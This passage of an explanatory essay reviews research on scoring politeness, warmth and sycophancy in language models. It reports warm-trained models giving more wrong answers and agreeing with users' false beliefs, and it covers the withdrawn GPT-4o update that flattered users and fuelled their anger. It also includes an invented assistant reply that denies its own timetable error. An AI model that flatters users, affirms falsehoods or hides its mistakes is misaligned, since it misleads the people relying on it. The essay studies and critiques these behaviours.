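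In *Studying Politeness across Cultures using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo*, Li, Hickman and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem by building separate word lists for each language. Their tool, PoliteLex, has 26 categories with the same names in English and Mandarin, but each language's words come from research on that language. The Mandarin list, for instance, includes the respectful pronoun *nín* and honorific terms for someone else's parents. Native speakers rated 5,300 American tweets and 5,300 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network.

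Several of the shared categories don't matter equally on the two sites. Gratitude was more strongly associated with politeness on Weibo than on Twitter. Informal language, mentions of death and most pronouns were also more strongly associated with impoliteness on Weibo. These differences suggest unequal loadings, although they could also arise because people discuss different things on the two sites.

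Programs trained on the posts predicted politeness well in both languages, with *F1 scores* of 0.886 for Mandarin and 0.774 for English. An F1 score combines the share of a program's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. But two programs can each work well in their own language without sharing a scale. Li, Hickman and colleagues mention a Mandarin invitation that translates as "Come and eat with us, or I will get mad at you!" A Mandarin speaker could take it as generous, while an American might find it very rude. If each program accurately reflects its own readers, the invitation should score high in Mandarin and low in English.

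### One quality score in three languages

Some researchers use a single formula for every language instead. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested whether language models give better answers to polite prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. They wrote a collection of 1,500 prompts, called PLUM, in five styles from friendly to condescending. They sent each prompt to five models with no earlier conversation, again after a polite one, and again after a rude one, which produced 22,500 replies.

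The study varies the user's politeness, not the model's. Mehta and colleagues score the replies by averaging eight equally weighted automatic measures: coherence, clarity, depth, responsiveness, context retention, freedom from toxicity, conciseness and readability. None of these measures whether the reply is polite or true.

At least two of the eight rely on tools for English. Clarity comes from a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled for grammar, which gives it no evident basis for judging Hindi. Readability uses the Flesch formula:

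$\mathrm{FRE} = 206.835 - 1.015\,w - 84.6\,s$

Here $w$ is the average number of words per sentence and $s$ is the average number of syllables per word. Rudolf Flesch chose these constants for English, and Spanish words tend to have more syllables. Suppose an English reply and an equally readable Spanish one both average 15 words per sentence, but the English words average 1.5 syllables and the Spanish ones 2. The formula gives the English reply 64.7 and the Spanish reply 22.4. Mehta and colleagues divide this result by 100 and average it with the other seven measures, so being in Spanish lowers the reply's final score by about 0.05.

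That loss is nearly as big as the reported difference between the languages. Averaged over all models and prompt styles, the scores were 0.606 for English, 0.542 for Spanish and 0.521 for Hindi. Mehta and colleagues take English's higher score as a sign that the models still handle English best. This may well be true, but the comparison requires scalar invariance, and the readability measure alone could plausibly explain most of the gap between English and Spanish.

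Native or near-native speakers revised the prompts and agreed closely on which style each one belonged to, with an average kappa of 0.83. That agreement validates the prompts, but in the evaluation as described, no speakers of the three languages rate the replies, so it doesn't establish that the score tracks quality in any of those languages.

Comparisons within one language are safer, because a constant penalty for Spanish affects every Spanish reply alike. Replies to blunt or challenging Spanish prompts ("Seriously? You don't already know...?") scored 0.068 higher than replies to friendly ones, a statistically significant difference. Prompt style had no significant effect in English or Hindi, so Mehta and colleagues' own test doesn't support their recommendation to use deferential prompts for Hindi. Even the Spanish result depends on the score tracking quality in Spanish. If blunt prompts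 only led to shorter words, the readability score would rise even if the answers were no better.

### What models associate with a dialect

People who speak the same language can also get different scores because of their dialect. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied how language models represent the warmth and competence of the people who write to them. They asked three small open models to write messages from imaginary users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They fed each model's messages back into it and recorded its internal activity. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from this activity whether a message was written to sound warm or cold, and competent or incompetent.

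Four language-technology researchers compared pairs of the messages, and their choices generally matched the traits, with a kappa of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence. So the probes reflect associations that people at least partly share.

Deas and McKeown then applied the probes to 400 tweets. For Llama 3.1, tweets that more closely resembled African American Language tended to score lower for warmth (a correlation of −0.32) and competence (−0.52). African American Language is their term for the variety of English associated with most, but not all, African Americans in the United States. Dialect was thus associated with about 10% of the variation in warmth scores and 27% of the variation in competence scores (the squares of the correlations).

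The tweets differed in subject as well as dialect, so Deas and McKeown also compared texts in African American Language with counterparts with the same content in the English typical of white Americans. The African American Language texts still scored lower, with a *t*-value of −24.78 for competence and −3.89 for warmth. These values are strong evidence that the gaps aren't due to chance, but they don't show how large the gaps are, because a *t*-value also depends on the number of comparisons.

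The probes score users' messages, not assistants' replies. They are relevant to style metrics partly because a judge model might have similar associations and rate a considerate reply as less warm or less competent when it uses African American Language. Researchers would have to test that directly with matched replies.

The associations could also distort scores by changing the replies that users get. On 2,000 real prompts, the models used more hedges when the probe rated the user as less competent. The estimate for Llama 3.1 implies about 3.3 times as many hedging terms at the probe's lowest possible competence rating as at its highest, with warmth and length held constant. Deas and McKeown didn't test whether speakers of African American Language receive more hedges, but their results make it plausible. If they do, a program that counts hedges as polite would give higher scores to replies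 in which the model treated the user as less competent.

### Raters, training text and scoring rules

Suppose an assistant tells someone, "Good looking out. You still got till Friday to send the form." "Good looking out" is a common way to say thanks in African American Language. The assistant has thanked the person and given the deadline, but its reply could get a low politeness score for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy.

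Raters may be biased. If they don't know an expression, or think a dialect sounds careless, they will rate a reply as less polite than the person who received it would. Even a well-built classifier trained on their ratings will reproduce that judgement. Asking people who use the dialect to rate the same texts would expose the problem.

The training text may be biased even if no rater is. Nobody rated the tweets for Deas and McKeown's probes, so the gap came from what the models had learned. Deas and McKeown suggest that tweets in general scored low because developers increasingly filter training data to favour educational writing. SocioT Warmth doesn't learn from ratings either, so recruiting more varied raters wouldn't change its scores.

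Formality may be one way that training text lowers a dialect's scores. Srinivasan and Choi ran their politeness classifier on informal sentences and formal rewrites of them. The classifier gave the formal version a higher probability of being polite in 68% of the English pairs, though it usually assigned both versions the same label. The rewrites mostly changed things like contractions, punctuation and capital letters. A dialect that rarely appears in formal writing could lose points in the same way, especially if a researcher uses the probability rather than the label as the score.

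Finally, the scoring rule may be at fault. A word list that contains "thanks" and "appreciate" but not "good looking out" will miss the gratitude in the reply, even if the list is based on fair ratings and varied texts. This fault is the easiest to fix, because someone can add the phrase. The Flesch formula has the same kind of error when applied to Spanish, and using Spanish-speaking raters wouldn't correct it unless researchers also replaced the formula's constants.

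### How much do shared strategies help?

Defenders of a common measure can reply, with Brown and Levinson, that politeness varies less than all this implies. When Kato asked how people would explain politeness to a child, both Americans and Japanese most often mentioned using the right words, such as "please" and "thank you", followed by consideration for others' feelings. Pizziconi's view that Japanese speakers use honorifics strategically, much as English speakers use their own polite forms, also supports this reply. The results for nine languages show that a program can learn a good deal about politeness in Hindi from requests in English.

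These similarities make it reasonable to start with the same broad categories, such as gratitude, apology and consideration, and then look for the forms they take in each language. Li, Hickman and colleagues built PoliteLex in roughly this way. The shared categories also give a developer some reason to use an English-trained classifier to choose between two Hindi drafts, as long as Hindi speakers check a sample of its choices.

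But these results don't show that scores in different languages are on the same scale. In the invented example, the program ranks every pair of replies correctly within English and within language B, but scores every reply in B a point too low. So an accuracy of 86.8% in Hindi doesn't rule out a large error when comparing Hindi with English. Speakers of two languages may also share a politeness strategy but expect different amounts of it. If one group thanks people for every small favour and the other only for large ones, the same "thank you" could be routine to the first group and unusually warm to the second.

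## What happens when a model is trained to sound warmer?

The same score can also mean different things before and after training, because a model can learn warmer wording while its advice stays the same or gets worse.

In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer and then counted their wrong answers.

### Five models and 3,667 rewritten replies

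The researchers started from 1,617 conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to make each reply warmer without changing the facts, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then used the rewrites for *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. The models were Meta's Llama-8b and Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Alibaba's Qwen-32b, and GPT-4o itself, all of which have since been replaced by newer models.

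SocioT Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the rewrites and then levelled off, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested each model after its second pass. Relying on SocioT alone would have been rather circular, because the rewriting instructions specified the voice of a close friend and SocioT measures how well a text fits phrases such as "The friend said". But human raters also found the trained models warmer than the originals.

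The researchers then asked each model questions with known answers on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medicine (MedQA). GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample of 235, it agreed with the two human markers 90% and 86% of the time.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. A regression that allowed for differences between models and tasks put the average increase at 7.43 points. Its coefficient for warmth training was 0.4266, which means that the odds of a wrong answer were multiplied by

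$e^{0.4266} \approx 1.53$

A model that used to be wrong 20% of the time would therefore be wrong about 28% of the time.

The 2025 version of the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues includes some of the replies. One question asked which war without American participation had the most casualties. The warm GPT-4o began, "It's really special to hear that you feel comfortable sharing with me". It then named World War II and mentioned the United States' significant role in it.

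### Sad users and false beliefs

People often tell a chatbot how they feel or what they think the answer is, so Ibrahim and colleagues added such remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness ("I'm feeling down about everything lately") and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

When the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" when asking for the capital of France, warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models. In the 2025 analysis, the warm models' error rate was 7.6 points higher even when the user stated no belief, so about 3.4 of the 11 points came from greater sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user.

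The averages also hide large differences between the models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost through warmth training, according to the 2025 version.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Mistral-Small | 15 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen-32b | 10 | 21 | 13 | 28 |
| Llama-70b | 5 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
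| GPT-4o | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Three of the five models lost more accuracy with sad users than on plain questions, while Mistral-Small and GPT-4o lost less. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which fits the results for Qwen-32b much better than those for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five.

### Four checks on the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues first checked for a general loss of ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

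Length was another possible cause, since the warm replies were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877 for the original ones) and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth training only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

For the third check, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning concise, direct and unemotional. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. This is the strongest evidence that the training process itself didn't cause the loss of accuracy, at least for those three models. Mistral-Small lost the most accuracy on plain questions, but the researchers didn't train a cold version of it, so its loss could have come from the training process.

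Cold training raised Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions by 7 points, so comparing the warm Llama with the cold one would exaggerate how much warmth training reduces accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

Finally, instead of training three models to be warmer, they asked for warmth in a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions. The losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent than with training. In the 2025 results, the warm prompt made Llama-70b 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions, but 3.7 points less accurate when users were both sad and mistaken.

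### What did the rewriting change?

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. GPT-4o followed more specific instructions when it rewrote the replies.

| Instruction | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Express empathy, and acknowledge and validate feelings | How the reply responds to emotion |
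| Reassure, encourage and comfort | How hopeful the reply sounds |
| Use contractions and a relaxed, conversational style | Formality |
| Say "we" and suggest an ongoing rapport | Closeness |
| Preserve all factual details | Nothing, if GPT-4o obeyed |

None of these instructions requires the candour that makes a friend trustworthy, such as pointing out a mistake kindly. Koch and colleagues divide warmth into friendliness and morality, and the instructions cover friendliness in detail but morality hardly at all. The experiment therefore tested friendliness, validation, closeness and informality together, and we can't tell which of these caused the errors.

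Training a model to validate feelings could plausibly cause errors, since the model might also learn to affirm beliefs. But Mistral-Small made many more errors on plain trivia questions, which express no feelings to validate. Training a separate model on each instruction would help identify which ones cause errors. If informality alone caused none, a developer could make a model chattier without making it less accurate.

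In the paper's defence, its definition concerns what users infer, and a user who doesn't know the answer may well trust a friendly reply that is wrong. Developers who want a warmer assistant may also ask for much the same combination of qualities. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer has this effect, and they note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training. They add that their tests may overstate the risk if people rarely share something personal when asking a factual question.

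### Was it the warmth or the training data?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control that the *Nature* study lacked. They trained models on ChatGPT conversations from the same source with the replies unchanged. If warmth causes the errors, these models should make fewer errors than models trained on warm rewrites.

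Training on the warm replies lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, slightly less than the 6.3 points lost by training on the untouched replies, averaged over three small models and three of the tests (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA). Shi and colleagues attribute much of the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations, which have many turns, and the tests, which mostly consist of single questions.

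That seems hard to reconcile with the cold models, which were trained on the same kind of conversation and lost little or no accuracy. But Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the size at which Ibrahim and colleagues also saw some general damage. They also ran TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests, which leave less room for a model's style to affect its answer. Neither team trained the same model on warm, cold and untouched replies, so the disagreement is unresolved.

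In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues took 4,803 training examples from ten datasets chosen to match the skills being tested, and had GPT-4o write two versions of the replies. One version used a warm tone throughout. The other, which they call adaptive, used a direct tone for mathematics and law, a firm one for users pressing a false claim, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one only for emotional support. This time, warm training barely lowered scores on the three tests of factual accuracy, but it lowered all three models' scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

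| Model | MASK score before | After warm training | After adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Both versions used the same questions, so the difference between the last two columns is good evidence that misplaced warmth can make a model less honest, even when it is still able to give the correct answer. This result suggests that warmth is at least one cause of unreliability, although Shi and colleagues conclude that it is not the root cause.

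Their findings on emotional users also differ from the earlier ones. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions, MASK scores rose for both models, with or without further training. Medical reasoning usually got worse. The accuracy of Llama without further training fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes answered emotional medical questions by referring the user to crisis support.

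In the study, people rated how empathetic several replies to the same question were. Of two replies, the one people rated more empathetic got the higher SocioT score only 31% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. But warm training on the 4,803 examples raised all three models' average SocioT scores. SocioT can apparently detect a general shift in style and still rank individual replies poorly.

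### How ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy

Tests with known answers can't show whether a model is too kind to a user who describes a quarrel with a flatmate. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) created a test for such cases in *ELEPHANT*. Their team includes Ibrahim and the three researchers who built SocioT Warmth. They define *social sycophancy* as protecting a user's face too much, by either affirming the user or avoiding challenging them.

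They classify avoiding a challenge as protecting negative face. This departs from Brown and Levinson, who treated disagreement mainly as a threat to positive face.

ELEPHANT has four categories. For the first three, GPT-4o decides whether a reply has a certain feature, and the score is the model's rate minus the human rate on the same prompts:

$S = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the model's reply to prompt $i$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $h_i$ is defined the same way for a person's reply. The table shows average rates for 11 models and for people on 3,027 requests for advice.

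| Category | What counts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Affirms the user's feelings or point of view | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedges or suggests instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepts the assumptions in the user's message | 88% | 60% |

Three trained annotators checked 150 replies per category, and GPT-4o matched their majority at least 83% of the time.

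Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had blamed the writer in every post. The models still exceeded the human rates by 50 points for validation, 57 for indirectness and 34 for framing.

Some of the gap from the human baseline may reflect how people write on forums, since Reddit users can be blunt with strangers. One of Cheng and colleagues' examples of validation is a reply telling a new mother that finding it awkward to make friends is "completely normal". They acknowledge that validation may be helpful there.

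The fourth category, *moral sycophancy*, doesn't depend on how polite people are on Reddit. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers were in the right and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. In 48% of these pairs, on average, the models told both people they weren't at fault. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-8B.

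Siding with both parties is clearly inconsistent if the two versions contain the same facts, but often they don't. Wang (2026) found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. If a retelling omits the detail that put someone at fault, "not at fault" may be a fair verdict. Keeping only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 points, but a good deal remained.

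This kind of affirmation can affect what people do next. In experiments with 2,405 people, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

Human preferences may be one source of the problem. In three datasets of people's and models' choices between replies, 38% of the preferred replies to requests for advice contained validation, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred replies were also more often indirect (58% compared with 54%), but no more likely to accept the user's framing. These differences are small, though training could amplify them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests more directly when the behaviour appears, by applying ELEPHANT to every published stage of three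 models' training.

### When a warm reply is also correct

A reply can acknowledge someone's feelings and still tell them they are wrong. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested whether ELEPHANT detects such replies. For 50 ELEPHANT prompts, they had a model write two replies with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning. One ended with the conclusion the evidence supported, and the other endorsed the user.

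| ELEPHANT category | Flagged when the conclusion was sound | Flagged when it endorsed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 100% | 96% |
| Indirectness | 0% | 0% |
| Framing | 10% | 88% |

Validation flagged nearly every reply because it was detecting sympathy. It flagged one reply that sympathised with a recruiter and then told him he had caused real harm by promising a candidate a job. Framing did much better here, but it also flagged many correct replies in a further experiment with more varied styles.

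A high validation rate shows that a model often affirms people's feelings, but someone has to read the rest of the reply to know whether this is sycophancy. The same problem affects any attempt to show that a warmer model is more sycophantic. If the measure of sycophancy counts sympathy, it will rise with warmth by definition. Ibrahim and colleagues avoid this in their main results by counting wrong answers.

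### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's tests before the release gave little warning. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

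The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI's training gave too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. A user may well give a thumbs up to a reply that takes their side in an argument, then regret the advice a week later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

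OpenAI said that GPT-5 would be less sycophantic. In ELEPHANT, it did better than most models at giving direct advice, but it accepted the user's assumptions in 95% of the statements designed to test this, the highest rate of all 11 models. After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer in August 2025 and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. That claim is hard to interpret without knowing what the tests measured, since a test of factual agreement could miss a model that sides with both parties to a quarrel.

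*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares chat apps with the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. Developers often tune the apps for warmth and rapport, so a sycophancy rate measured through a programming interface may not match what most people experience.

### Goodhart's law

The thumbs-up ratings are an example of *Goodhart's law*. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A proxy can be informative as long as nobody is trying to raise it, but the easiest way to raise it may have little to do with the target.

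Suppose a warmth score $W$ is the sum of the care a reply shows, $c$, and its number of sympathetic phrases, $p$. If training adds three phrases and reduces care by one unit, the score changes by

$\Delta W = \Delta c + \Delta p = -1 + 3 = 2$

A developer who looks only at $W$ would see an improvement. Before training, $W$ might have ranked models quite well, because the more caring models also used more sympathetic phrases.

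Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on rewritten replies and used SocioT only to follow progress, so their experiment resembles training on a warmth score but doesn't do so directly. Shi and colleagues came closer when they trained a small Qwen model with a reward based mainly on an empathy score. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty on MASK fell. They ran the experiment only once, with one model, and call the result preliminary.

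Scores for sycophancy have the same weakness. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write replies that minimised all three of ELEPHANT's single-reply scores, most of the replies ignored what the user was going through. A developer who trained on those scores could get a cold model and count it as progress. For similar reasons, Pulipaka and colleagues ask that their own benchmark not be used for training.

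### Can a model be warmer without being less accurate?

FIGS, a benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, scores sycophancy and the acknowledgement of feelings separately, so it can show whether improving one harms the other. In each of its 500 scenarios, a simulated user talks to an assistant for ten turns and presses it for a preferred answer. A judge model decides whether the assistant gave in without good reason, and whether it acknowledged what the user had shared without exaggerating or dismissing it.

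Pulipaka and colleagues tested the assistants with a basic system prompt and with another that told them to put accuracy first. They also tested four of the models with a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows how often two of these models failed.

| Model | Prompt | Sycophancy failures | Acknowledgement failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Basic | 64.4% | 5.5% |
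| | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| | Both | 24.9% | Under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Basic | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| | Both | 8.2% | Under 1% |

The accuracy prompt greatly reduced sycophancy but made both models much more likely to ignore or misrepresent people's feelings. The combined prompt cut their sycophancy by more than half without this side effect. So current models can be both warm and firm more often than they are by default.

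Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the combined prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, which gave it an advantage in their test. Even with that prompt, Gemini gave in about a quarter of the time. Their judge also assesses whether a model holds a justified position, which is different from checking answers about medicine or history.

The change might last longer with adaptive training than with a prompt, but the gains so far are modest. On one test, adaptive training raised Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, so Llama still agreed with the user more than 90% of the time. It slightly improved the quality of Llama's and DeepSeek's emotional support but made Qwen's worse.

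Shi and colleagues chose the tone based on the dataset each question came from, so a medical question always got a professional answer. But a frightened person asking about warfarin needs precision and some comfort in the same reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, which would show a model how to do both.

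## Can a score for style reveal a model's character?

A model trained on therapists' examples of kind but honest disagreement might disagree kindly with people who sound like therapy clients but give in to an angry customer. Its honesty would then be a manner it shows in one kind of conversation. Character is supposed to be a disposition that holds across situations, including ones that haven't arisen. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Similarly, a candid model would admit a mistake if it made one. Correct replies can't show that a model is candid, because they give it no mistake to admit.

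### Replies that cost something

Most conversations reveal little about a model's character, because an uncaring model has as much reason to be pleasant as a caring one. Conversations reveal more when treating someone well has a drawback. For a person, that might mean being embarrassed or losing money. A model probably faces neither, but training often rewards it for pleasing users and finishing tasks. Those rewards discourage it from refusing a request, disagreeing, admitting an error, or leaving a decision to a user who is about to reject its advice.

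The value of a reply as evidence depends on how much likelier it is to come from one kind of model than from the other:

$\mathrm{LR} = \dfrac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{caring model})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{uncaring model})}$

Suppose caring models sympathise with a tired user 95% of the time and uncaring ones 90% of the time. A sympathetic reply then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in favour of the model being caring. If caring models admit an awkward mistake 80% of the time and uncaring ones 20%, one admission has a ratio of 4. Ten sympathetic replies would have a combined ratio of only about 1.7, even if each were independent evidence. These figures are invented, but a style metric mostly scores replies like the sympathetic one, which caring and uncaring models give at similar rates.

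### Traits and situations

Psychologists have long argued over whether people have dispositions of this kind. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children who cheated in one setting were often honest in another. Walter Mischel reviewed many such studies in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and concluded that broad traits predict what someone does in a particular situation rather poorly, with correlations seldom above 0.3. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit nearer 0.2, where a trait accounts for about 4% of the variation in a specific behaviour.

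Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is like a single question in an exam, and that psychologists should average over many. If behaviour in any two situations has a correlation of $r$, the average over $k$ situations should correlate with the average over another $k$ at

$R = \dfrac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$

With $r = 0.2$ and $k = 25$, $R$ is about 0.86. People can therefore have stable averages even though any one act is hard to predict.

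Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later offered a different answer. They observed children at a summer camp and found that many had stable "if–then" patterns. Two children could have the same average level of aggression, but one might lash out when an adult warned him and not when another child teased him, while the other did the opposite.

Epstein's argument gives some support to averaging style scores over thousands of conversations, since the average will be steady. But if the program scores wording, the average will still measure only wording. An average also gives little weight to rare situations. If only two conversations in a hundred require a model to admit a mistake, a model that never does so can still behave well in the other 98. Mischel and Shoda's patterns seem closer to what developers need to know, because a model that is considerate to cheerful users and condescending to confused ones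 has a serious fault that its average could hide.

### Four replies about a train

Suppose an assistant tells a man that his last train home leaves at 23:40, and he books a late dinner. When he asks it to check, it looks at the timetable again and finds that the train leaves at 22:40.

| | Respectful treatment | Disrespectful treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite wording** | "I'm sorry, I misread the timetable. Your last train is at 22:40, so you could move dinner or take a taxi home." | "Thank you for checking, and I'm sorry for any worry! It's 23:40, so please relax and enjoy your dinner." |
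| **Blunt wording** | "It's 22:40. I misread it. Move dinner or get a taxi." | "It's 23:40, as I said. Stop worrying." |

Both replies on the right protect the assistant's earlier answer at the man's expense. A count of thanks, apologies and "please" scores the polite replies 1 (respectful) and 3 (disrespectful), and both blunt replies 0. The count separates polite wording from blunt wording, but it doesn't distinguish between the two blunt replies, and it ranks the polite falsehood above the polite correction.

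A style metric fails here because the disrespect lies in a wrong number. It would do better if the disrespect were in the words, as in "Any idiot can read a timetable." A judge model with the timetable could sort all four replies correctly, but this would show only how the assistant had treated this man on this occasion. The same assistant might admit the mistake to him and deny it to someone who had sworn at it.

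### What models report about themselves

Asking a model about its character is easier than watching it in awkward situations, and many researchers have given models personality questionnaires. Both this method and style metrics rely on the assumption that a model's choice of words is a guide to what it will do. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) borrows psychologists' distinction between self-reports, observers' ratings and direct records of behaviour, and argues that research on language models has relied almost entirely on the first two. It warns that "Lexical evidence is not behavioral evidence." That is slightly too strong, because a language model's main behaviour is producing words. A marker count does record behaviour, but only the use of those markers.

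*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. The questionnaires covered self-regulation and the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The behavioural tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's conflicting opinion and recorded whether it changed its answer.

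The models' self-descriptions were fairly stable, but only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of its links went in the expected direction.

Han and colleagues also instructed the models to be agreeable. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received this instruction by at least 36, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by at most 1.4. This counts against the questionnaire, because a large change in the answers came with almost no change in what the models did. It doesn't necessarily reflect badly on the models, since a developer might be pleased with one that is agreeable without giving in.

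Perhaps the Big Five are too broad. In the later study, Kocielnik, Han and their team asked models about their intentions in a specific task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a game. In people, intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. Across 11 models, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. On the same tasks, the best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 or 0.07.

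However, the models answered the questions and did the tasks in the same conversation, so they could have been following what they had just written. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a fresh conversation, the link between the models' answers and their sycophantic behaviour collapsed. Sycophancy was also inconsistent from one conversation to another, while implicit bias was almost perfectly consistent. Some behaviour therefore seems to be a lasting property of a model, but sycophancy, which matters most for telling warmth from flattery, depended heavily on what was already in the conversation.

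The questionnaires may also have performed poorly because psychologists wrote them for people. Contreras avoided this problem by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too often. The scales were highly reliable (Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93), but their average correlation with human ratings of the same models' behaviour was 0.09. People agreed fairly well about which models were most guarded, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reported guardedness. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below average, but people rated it far above average.

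On one scale, responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings and only 0.18 with people's. With 25 models, this difference is only suggestive, but it is a reason for caution about using one language model to confirm what another has written about itself. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios, and the self-reports of 25 models still predicted their behaviour poorly, so a mismatch between the statements and the scenarios does not explain the poor prediction.

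### How researchers judge character training

Developers try to create character as well as measure it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes *character training* as the part of a model's later training that shapes its personality, values and manner. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3. Researchers write down traits, and the model generates questions about them, writes several answers to each, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the traits. The model then learns from its own rankings.

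In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a version of character training that anyone can run. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including "sarcastic", "loving" and "flourishing" (an assistant that tells hard truths). A larger model then generated replies as each persona, and the researchers trained three small models to favor those replies over their own. Finally, they trained the small models on essays about their new character and on conversations the models had with themselves.

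| Test | Evidence of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
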